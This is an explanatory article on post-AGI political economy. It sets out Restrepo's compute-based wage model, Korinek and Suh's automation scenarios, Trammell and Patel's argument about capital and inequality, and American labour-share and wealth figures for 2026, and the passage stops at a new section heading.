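# Post-AGI Political Economy: Power, Ownership and Economic Institutions After Transformative AI

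## What does this field study, and what words does it need?

Post-AGI political economy is the study of how people would earn, own and govern if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most or all of the work that people now do. The subject grew out of economics, and political scientists and AI researchers have since joined in. Most households today live mainly on wages, and governments depend on taxing those wages. Governments and firms also need people to do their work, which gives them some reason to keep those people content. Even someone who owns nothing can strike, quit or emigrate. If machines could do the work, people might lose both their income and their leverage, and researchers in this field ask what, if anything, would replace that income and leverage.

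No post-AGI economy exists yet, and forecasts of when one might arrive are shaky. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of the field's founders, acknowledges this in an account of the research programme for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of mostly academic economists. He argues that the question is still worth studying because the consequences would be very large if the forecasts came true.

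*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides economic history into three ages, each with its own formula for output, *Y*. Before the industrial revolution, the formula was *Y* = *A*·*F*(*T*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Land was fixed, so population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to survive on. In the industrial age, machines and buildings, *K*, replaced land in the formula, giving *Y* = *A*·*F*(*K*, *L*). People could build more machines whenever it was profitable, but they could not quickly increase the number of workers. Labour became scarce, and wages in advanced countries rose along with output, about 20-fold. For an age of AGI, Korinek writes *Y* = *A*·*F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for AI and robots. Here a machine worker adds to output just as a human one does, and firms can build machine workers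 without limit, so labour would lose the scarcity that had made it valuable. Much of the dispute among economists in this field is about whether machines can substitute for human workers in this way.

### Two names for the technology

Writers use "AGI" and "transformative AI" loosely, and some of their disagreements are about what the words mean. Korinek uses AGI for systems that match or exceed people at intellectual tasks, and separately assumes that robots able to do any physical job will soon follow.

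Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, folds the two together. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute, meaning the computing capacity of chips and data centres, into every kind of useful work. For each kind of work the total done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that goes into the task, and α is the amount of compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. While a job is beyond machines, α is infinite. AGI has arrived once α is finite for every job, physical jobs included.

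Restrepo's definition concerns what is feasible and leaves open how much anyone would automate. Suppose that replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 2 units of compute and replacing an hour of nursing takes 500. AGI exists in that world by Restrepo's definition, but while compute is scarce it would make sense to automate the bookkeeping and leave the nursing to people. Restrepo treats the "human touch" as a high α, meaning that it takes a lot of compute to replace. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that is always available, never tires and draws on the skill of the best therapists alive. Readers who think some customers will insist on a human at any price will disagree with Restrepo here, and Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, allow that demand for some human-made goods and services may survive. In *Discussion*,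 a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praised the definition for being economic, which makes it possible to argue rigorously about the effects.

Transformative AI has two meanings. The older, from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it by its results, as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, collects ways to quantify it. One proposal is output growth of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. Another, from the investor Vinod Khosla, is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The draft notes that the second test is flawed because people invent new tasks as old ones disappear; machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what workers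 did in 1800.

Korinek and Lockwood instead define transformative AI by ability, as machines, including robots, that can perform essentially all economically valuable work. This is close to what Restrepo calls AGI, so authors can use different terms for the same machines or mean different things by the same term. If transformative AI is defined by its results, nobody could confirm it until the transformation was well under way, whereas AGI in Restrepo's sense could exist for years while a shortage of compute kept most people in their jobs. It is least confusing to use AGI for cognitive work, to note when an author includes physical work, and to use transformative AI for systems that can do nearly everything or that change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

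### Words for who gets what

If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers, and $65 goes to the baristas and $35 to the owner for the use of the espresso machine and fittings, the labour share is 65% and the capital share is 35%. Economists calculate the same split for whole countries. In the developed world, the capital share has moved between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

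Whether capital's share of income rises as owners accumulate more capital depends on how easily capital can replace workers. Two inputs are gross substitutes if adding more of one raises its own share of income, and gross complements if adding more of one raises the other's share. Hammers and carpenters' labor are gross complements because a carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so extra hammers become cheap while labor becomes more expensive.

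Trammell and Patel explain the difference with a few families who own all the oases in a desert. Because water is scarce, they live well. Each family can gain by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises. Together they then earn less, and the gains go to everyone who drinks. The essay argues that capital owners have been in roughly this position because machines have needed workers. Robots that needed no workers would be like water that stayed valuable however much of it there was, so owners could keep building them and growing richer.

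The usual measure of how easily capital replaces labour is the elasticity of substitution, σ: the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, their shares of income stay constant. In the standard textbook formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income moves in proportion to (*K*/*L*) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If the capital share starts at one third and capital per worker doubles, the share falls to 20% with σ at 0.5 and rises to about 41% with σ at 2. The evidence so far favours complements, at least for the United States. Trammell and Patel support this with a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, all of which describe machines that needed people. They cite it against the French economist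 Thomas Piketty, who holds that capital has been a good substitute for labour for centuries.

Income from capital comes in two kinds, and the difference matters for tax. Suppose the café owner put in $100,000 and could have earned 5% on it elsewhere at the same risk. The owner needs $5,000 a year to make the café worth opening, and that is the normal return. If the café is the only one an airport allows beyond security, and it makes $20,000 a year, the other $15,000 is economic rent, which is different from the rent a tenant pays a landlord. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a government can tax economic rent without discouraging investment, because the owner would have opened the café anyway, while a tax on the normal return leads to fewer cafés. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. An AI company's high profits may be rent from a model that no rival can copy, or they may be the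 reward for investing billions in something that could have failed.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share income or wealth. It is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding, and it runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In a town where three quarters of the people own nothing and the rest split the wealth equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.75. Trammell and Patel give the same figure for wealth in the United States, and 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Wealth is far more unequal than income, which is one reason economists worry about a world in which most income comes from wealth.

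### How the field formed, and who pays for it

Economists were discussing AGI before the current generation of AI models. *The economics of artificial intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), an NBER volume mostly about machine learning, also covers the consequences of a "still-hypothetical" AGI. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) wrote a chapter in the same volume on how AI would affect income distribution and unemployment. The draft agenda, with its list of possible thresholds, came out of a workshop at Asilomar in California in March 2024.

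*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges". Three are familiar to economists: growth, innovation and income distribution. The other six concern the distribution of decision-making power, economic rivalry between countries, the flow of information, the dangers of AI, human well-being, and the transition to transformative AI. The challenge about power goes beyond the usual concerns of growth economics. Its questions in the 2024 draft include whether AI might concentrate economic power in a few companies or countries, and how it might shift political power.

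In September 2025 the same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, held a conference at Stanford. In the introduction to the conference volume, they report that Brynjolfsson told participants to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows for their own areas. The resulting book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies on subjects from research and competition to taxation and existential risk. NBER rules bar contributors from recommending policies, so they analyse options without endorsing any.

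David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, and colleagues held a workshop on the political questions a little earlier, in July 2025, called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the talks. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens can keep their welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Duvenaud came away thinking that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to still count after AGI arrives. A second workshop followed in San Diego that December.

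In 2026 the field gained permanent jobs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in January; Business Today quoted the posting as covering "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources". By June, when Patel interviewed them, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics and Trammell was Head of Economics at Epoch AI, a research non-profit. That month Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which sorts the main proposals for sharing wealth. Imas and Julian Jacobs assessed eleven policies in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by Google researchers whose essays do not represent Google's official view.

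The wider profession took notice in July, when Brynjolfsson and others organised a short statement, *We Must Act Now*, calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people. Axios (2026) counted sixteen Nobel laureates among the first signatories and nearly 2,000 names within days. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being urged to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed because he sees the pursuit of AGI as, in effect, a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

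A good part of the field's money comes from companies whose products it studies, and several of its researchers advise or work for them. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER initiative behind the Stanford conference. University funds paid for Korinek's 2024 paper, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab paid for the draft agenda. Epoch AI (2026) reported 2025 income of $10.3 million from donors and collaborators, and listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the clients that had commissioned work. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added Restrepo to its Economic Advisory Council. Korinek was also on the council while writing the tax paper with Lockwood. Brookings, which published a version of the paper, noted that the seat was unpaid and that Anthropic had no say in the analysis. Korinek has since taken leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic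 as one of the founding hires for its new institute. Another is Zoë Hitzig, who co-wrote the Stanford volume's chapter on centralised decision-making.

These ties do not make a derivation wrong, since anyone can check the algebra. Some of the results are also awkward for the companies. Restrepo finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero, and in Korinek and Lockwood's simple model of the most automated case, the optimal tax rate on AI capital is around 4%, not zero. The choice of premises deserves more suspicion. It is reasonable to assume that AGI will arrive and work forward from there, but AI companies describe the same future to their investors, and the assumption leaves aside Acemoglu's question of whether to aim for something else.

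### AI in late 2026, and what counts as evidence

No AI system yet does all the work that people do, but the systems in use in late 2026 are capable and getting cheaper very quickly. By January, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and models have improved a good deal since. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. In polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, and one in five workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

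Researchers have to infer what all this means for an economy after AGI, and they draw on four kinds of evidence. Formal models are the most common. With a model, an economist can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, and a critic can see which premise to attack. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models can share the same reasoning. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the labour share falls towards zero in "every canonical model of automation and growth" once automation goes far enough. In all of them, this happens because machines that can do everything and outnumber people collect most of the income. Models of the whole economy also need numbers that nobody has. Epoch AI built one called GATE, in which investment in AI feeds back into faster automation, and says that it still needs calibrating with real-world data.

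History can show that a mechanism has operated somewhere. Duvenaud came away from the July 2025 workshop thinking that historical analogies are useful because they tie abstract talk about AGI to concrete cases. These analogies are limited because every past society needed human labour, including those that treated their workers worst.

Current data are the firmest evidence about the present but the weakest guide to the eventual outcome. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that AI had caused no widespread displacement of workers, although what they call the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. These findings are consistent with either the early stage of a large change or a modest change that goes no further. Trammell and colleagues at Epoch AI also calculate that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage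 points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country.

Scenarios and forecasts make up the fourth kind. Korinek recommends scenario planning, in which analysts test the same policy against several assumptions about how far AI will go, so that a government doesn't have to rely on one of them. Forecasts record what informed people believe and are useful mostly for finding where they disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come. Faster progress in the laboratories would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

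## Would people still earn wages if machines could do every job?

People could still earn wages, perhaps good ones, once machines could do every job, even as labour's share of national income fell to almost nothing. Restrepo derives both results from a few assumptions, and following the derivation step by step makes it easier to see which one a doubter would have to reject.

### From two premises to one pool of resources

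The first premise is that AGI arrives, by which Restrepo means that a finite amount of compute can replace people in any kind of work. He counts the energy that machines need for physical work as part of the compute. The second premise is that the world's total compute, *Q*, grows without bound. He supports this mostly with historical data. Total computing capacity rose from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, and a 2023 estimate puts it at 10²¹. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, which is technically a bound but too distant to affect the argument.

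He then sorts work by asking what would happen if output grew forever. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both stay within limits. Restrepo thinks the bottlenecks likely include producing food and energy, doing science and defending the country. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support, the courts and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary. Courts can be important and still be supplementary, because the test is only whether a growing economy would need ever more judging.

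Restrepo's term "bottleneck" confused people at the Stanford conference, the economist Andrey Fradkin recalls in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Commenters wanted Restrepo to rename it, because most of them used the word for the one step in a process that AI cannot yet do. Fradkin's co-host, the economist Seth Benzell, explains Restrepo's idea in terms of the elasticity of substitution. Roughly, work is a bottleneck if the elasticity between it and everything else is 1 or lower, and supplementary if it is higher.

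Machines end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. An economy with AGI can always grow by spreading extra compute across all its tasks, so output can grow without limit. As output grows, the economy may need more and more of a bottleneck task such as producing energy, eventually more than a fixed number of people can do. If it doesn't, each extra hour of that work becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth more than any other use of the compute. In both cases, it becomes worthwhile to use compute for the task.

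Restrepo contends that this argument holds despite comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. If AI is like a very productive foreign country, people would still gain by specialising in what they are relatively good at, but they would be small relative to the AI economy. Suppose a large country trades with a small island that is relatively good at making wine. Even if the island makes only wine, it cannot meet the large country's demand, so the large country makes wine too, and its costs set the price. Similarly, people could not remain the only source of anything that a growing economy needs in ever larger amounts.

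Once compute does part of every bottleneck task, people and machines form a single pool of resources. In the earlier example, replacing an hour of bookkeeping took 2 units of compute and replacing an hour of nursing took 500. Someone who can do either should nurse, because each hour of nursing frees 500 units of compute for other uses. Restrepo calls this number the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU: the compute needed to replace the worker in the most compute-hungry work they can do. Write *H* for the CEU of the whole workforce added together. The model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, and if all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

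*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. If people keep some supplementary work to themselves, they contribute somewhat less than *A* × *H*, but output still grows in step with compute. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other, so a better computer makes an accountant more valuable. In this formula they only add, and another data centre does nothing for a nurse's pay.

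### A wage tied to the price of compute

In a competitive market, employers pay workers what they add to output, so the wage is

*W* = *A* × CEU.

If a unit of compute yields 10 cents of output, the nurse earns $50 an hour, which is what it would cost to replace the nurse with compute. Someone whose only skill is bookkeeping earns 20 cents an hour. That is still a positive wage, so positive wages alone are little comfort. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than *A* × CEU, the cost of replacing them with compute, because employers would otherwise switch to compute.

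Labour's share of income can be at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the figure is 10¹⁷, and replacing a person takes as much compute as their brain provides, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second. If the world's compute is also 8 × 10²⁶, labour gets half of all income. If there is 100 times as much compute, labour gets about 1%. The wage is the same in both cases, because neither *A* nor CEU has changed, but the economy is about 50 times larger in the second. Almost all of the extra income goes to whoever owns the compute.

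These brain figures are rough. With compute at the higher level, labour would get 0.1% of income under the low estimate and about 9% under the high one. AI might also need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job. Compute would have to double about twenty times from the 2023 estimate of 10²¹ before labour's share fell to half.

The formula describes a limit but not how long it would take to reach it. Benzell thinks it more than 90% likely that labour's share would fall from about 60% to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI, but less than 10% likely that it would fall below 1%. Fradkin doubts that a result about the limit is a good guide to the first hundred years.

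Wages could also keep growing. Restrepo extends the model to an economy where AI does the science too and the output from each unit of compute keeps rising. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (his parameter β equals 2), technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. His formula implies that wages would then grow by 10% a year, making workers much richer even as their share of income kept shrinking.

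### Better off than when?

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and work as people did before. If that would raise total output, a competitive economy would already be doing it, so those workers must be producing at least as much where they are. The theorem is about total wages, so individual workers can still earn very little, like the bookkeeper on 20 cents an hour.

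The theorem starts from an economy with no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that people want to know what happens if the economy moves from today's partial automation to full automation, and that the theorem leaves this open.

Korinek and Suh (2024) quantify the objection with an earlier model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks are gross complements, so the economy needs all of them.

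Suppose there are four machines for every worker, and each machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. While machines can do fewer than 80% of tasks, there are fewer workers for each remaining task than machines for each automated one, so labour is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine. Up to a point, automation raises wages by letting plentiful machines do more of the work, but it later lowers them as workers crowd into the few tasks left. Past 80%, some people are better off doing tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns exactly what a machine earns. Building more machines raises that threshold, and Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

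They simulate four versions of the race, starting from an economy in which labour gets 66% of income.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
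| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4 units, which falls by nearly two thirds to 0.5 after the collapse. Workers in their model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines, so the result is consistent with Restrepo's theorem, which sets that wage as a floor. Wages fall all the way to the floor because Korinek and Suh's machines substitute for people equally well in every task, which leaves people nothing to gain by specialising. In Restrepo's model, some tasks take much more compute than others, so people can earn more than the floor, but how much more depends on numbers that nobody has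 measured.

Wages depend on the speed of automation as well as its extent. If there are always some tasks that machines cannot do, Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and grow fastest at 9%. A government that cared only about wages could therefore gain by slowing automation, for example by reserving some jobs for people, but in the simulation the economy eventually gives up almost all of its potential output. Workers might have been able to buy more with lower wages and a share of that lost output.

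Two further changes to the model push wages in opposite directions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and this accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce by year 25. If machines also do research, wages eventually rise rapidly along with output. Korinek and Suh find that output could then reach infinity in finite time, whereas Restrepo finds only faster steady growth. This is because part of the growing output in Korinek and Suh's model is invested in more machines, while compute in Restrepo's model grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. Neither model includes both automated research and fixed resources, and the long-run path of wages depends on which effect is stronger.

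Restrepo acknowledges that scarce resources also weaken his wage floor, because a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Benzell gives the example of people who can't go back to whittling in the forest because AI has already taken the wood. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, which helps people who own some land. Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI, and raised it to 71% after discussing the paper.

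### A smooth path or a jagged one

The transition in Restrepo's model depends on what is in short supply. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a task well before doing so is worth the compute, and they start with the tasks that need the least compute. Wages in an occupation dip while people move out of a newly automated task and recover once they have moved. Total wages rise throughout.

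If a lack of good algorithms is what holds back automation, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Suppose a translator does manuals, novels and live interpreting in court. When machines take over manuals, the translator's wage may jump up or down, depending on how much the economy gains. Once machines have taken over all three tasks, the wage drops at once to its compute-equivalent level, because it had been higher only while nobody else could do the work. On this path, people whose jobs machines cannot yet do may earn large premiums for a while as others suddenly lose income. Restrepo sees a strong case for helping workers share that risk.

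Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and they think it may take a long time. Processor performance rose by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018, so growth in compute may come to depend on ever more spending. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that even if costs halved every year, employing people would remain cheaper for decades for many tasks that machines can already do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, which is much faster, but its estimate covers test questions and leaves out the expense of fitting a system into a workplace. Thompson and colleagues also pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which the best AI score was then 16%, against a human average of 62%. But by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted that month by the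 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Would people pay for a human?

The labour share is most likely to avoid vanishing if customers want some work done specifically by a person. Thompson and colleagues cite sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Benzell offers the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver shekels to a man of priestly descent. Fradkin could imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell pointed out that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

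Restrepo counts the "human touch" among the things compute can replace, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best treatment because a machine provided it. This is persuasive about medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so about football. Even if people keep paying to watch human footballers, labour's share of income could still fall towards zero. Economies can grow without automating everything, and human-only work keeps its share only if spending on it grows as fast as spending on everything else.

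In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas says he thinks spending would grow a good deal in what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. He starts from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changes in relative prices, account for more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he expects people to spend more on teachers, therapists, live performers and craftspeople.

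Imas adds evidence that exclusivity becomes more important as people get richer. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was one of a kind, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. A machine-made print seems easy to copy however few copies there are. The experiment tested only art, though, so it is weak evidence about work such as nursing. Imas notes that the more relational industries employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of those jobs exist because no machine can yet do them, so the figure is little evidence of what customers would choose if one could. He claims only that labour's share may fall, but not to zero.

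In the essay for Forethought, Trammell gives the best argument for the relational sector before explaining why he doubts it. Suppose that people's satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human-made goods *L* is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

People in this example care little for the human touch. Human-made goods can add at most 1 to their satisfaction, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth, labour gets about 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that they hardly want more, so they spend nearly all their money on human-made goods such as concerts.

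Trammell doubts that this would happen, partly because money could go to other things that would stay scarce, such as natural beaches, or that can absorb it without limit, such as lawsuits and arms races. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Most people already spend more evenings watching films than at the theatre, and the better machine-made entertainment gets, the more they would give up by spending an evening at a human performance, even if the ticket is free.

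His most important objection is that inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still get almost none of that income, because people spend it on newer products such as cars and smartphones. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages are less than 0.6% of GDP. AI would presumably speed up the invention of new products.

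Imas replies that industrial goods displaced craftsmen when most households were poor, and that richer households may choose differently. The economist Joachim Hubmer did find that rich people today spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, but he also found that labour's share of income in the United States has fallen as the country has grown richer. Both findings fit Trammell's explanation that at any given time the rich buy more human work, but over time new products shift everyone's spending towards machines.

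In their June interview, Patel raised a related problem with Imas: only people care whether a human made their coffee. People would spend part of their income on one another's work and part on goods from the automated economy, where machines supplying other machines would not hire baristas. Money would keep flowing out of the human economy, with little coming back. Imas did not offer a forecast, saying that economists lack even basic data on how demand for different goods responds to income and prices. Trammell has the stronger argument about the very long run, because his mechanism has operated for a thousand years, but Imas may be right for several decades, which would matter a lot to people alive then.

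### American wages and productivity in 2026

The American figures for 2026 may look like the start of labour's decline. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A narrower measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), workers' compensation as a share of the output of businesses outside farming, was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported 53.7% for the following quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

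Neither measure identifies a cause. Hubmer's evidence of a falling share comes from the decades before today's AI systems, and changes in accounting rules make even that trend uncertain. Imas told Patel about research that found no long-run fall once the accounting was held constant. The share also drops whenever firms' prices rise faster than their labour cost per unit of output, so a burst of inflation that outpaces pay can lower it without machines replacing anyone. Labour cost per unit rose by only 1.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By Imas's account, the proportion of Americans of prime working age who have a job is the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000.

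Productivity shows even less sign of AI. The Bureau reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. It also matches the average since 1947, according to Quartz's report on the earlier figures. If firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, output per hour should be growing faster, because they would be producing as much with fewer hours of work. AI could still be raising productivity while a slowdown elsewhere hides the gain, and the national average cannot separate the two.

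## Who would own the capital, and would inequality keep growing?

If labour's share of income fell to almost nothing, people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel conclude that if governments did little in response, income would become more unequal than in any country on record, and the gap would probably keep growing. They propose a steep tax on capital, ideally a global one.

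In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that large fortunes grow faster than small ones because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. In his account, only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process.

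Trammell and Patel think Piketty overlooked that as long as capital and labour are gross complements, building more machines lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which has kept accumulation in check. Besides the 77 studies that support this, they argue that if machines could already replace workers, as Piketty believes, machines could build more machines, and each advance in technology could permanently raise the growth rate. Growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady for centuries.

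Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce and its share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily then. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and adjusting for depreciation and prices.

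Their argument about the future has four premises:

1. Machines can replace people in making everything people value, so that adding machines no longer pushes wages up and returns down.
2. Some people keep saving more of their income than others, or earning higher returns.
3. Owners keep their fortunes and pass them on largely intact.
4. Governments do not redistribute much.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes several of these premises but agrees that the conclusion follows from them if some unstated premises are added. Trammell and Patel's argument requires that capital is abundant and that every good has a machine-made version customers accept as a close substitute, but it does not require human work to disappear.

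### The one-time jump

Some of the rise in inequality would happen only once. As capital's share of income approached 100%, the distribution of income would come to match the distribution of wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would therefore rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the figure for wealth, and stop there. (Trammell originally gave 0.83 for wealth and replaced it in January 2026, after the UBS report behind it had gone offline.)

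But people own different kinds of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of it is their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would want to buy it. Land might eventually become valuable as a site for solar panels and robot factories, but little of a typical house's price is for land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

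Company shares should gain much more value, and their ownership is far more concentrated. Of every $100 of public stock that American households own, the richest 1% hold $54, the next 9% hold $39, the next 40% hold $6 and the poorest half hold $1. That implies a Gini coefficient of about 0.9, and Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above it because holdings within the richest 1% are also very unequal. If share prices doubled, the average household in the top 1% would gain about 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

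Many Americans own shares, but most have only a small stake, so the number of owners tells us little about who would receive the income. In 2022, 58% of American families held some stock. Gallup found that 58% of adults owned stock in April 2026, the first meaningful decline in its figures since 2016, according to a Motley Fool article.

Wealth in the United States has already become more concentrated. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of households held 22.5% of household wealth in 1990 and 31.9% at the end of 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives a newer figure of 32.5%, the highest since records began in 1989, and puts the bottom half's share at 2.3%.

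Much of the recent increase comes from share prices, which investment in AI has helped push up. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Middle-income families have more of their wealth in homes, whose prices have been growing more slowly, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, economist Moritz Kuhn describes inequality as a race between the housing market and the stock market. Over three years, the wealth of the top 0.1% grew by 40% and that of the bottom 90% by 20%.

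This looks like a small version of the jump, but it is weak evidence that the jump has begun. Share prices depend on expected future profits, and a crash would reverse much of the gain. Trammell and Patel's argument is about the income from shares, and they accept that share prices might fall. Piketty's estimates also show the top 1% gaining since the 1970s, long before today's AI. He told the news service Stateline that the concentration is entirely due to policy, and that politics can change course quickly.

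### Which owners would gain?

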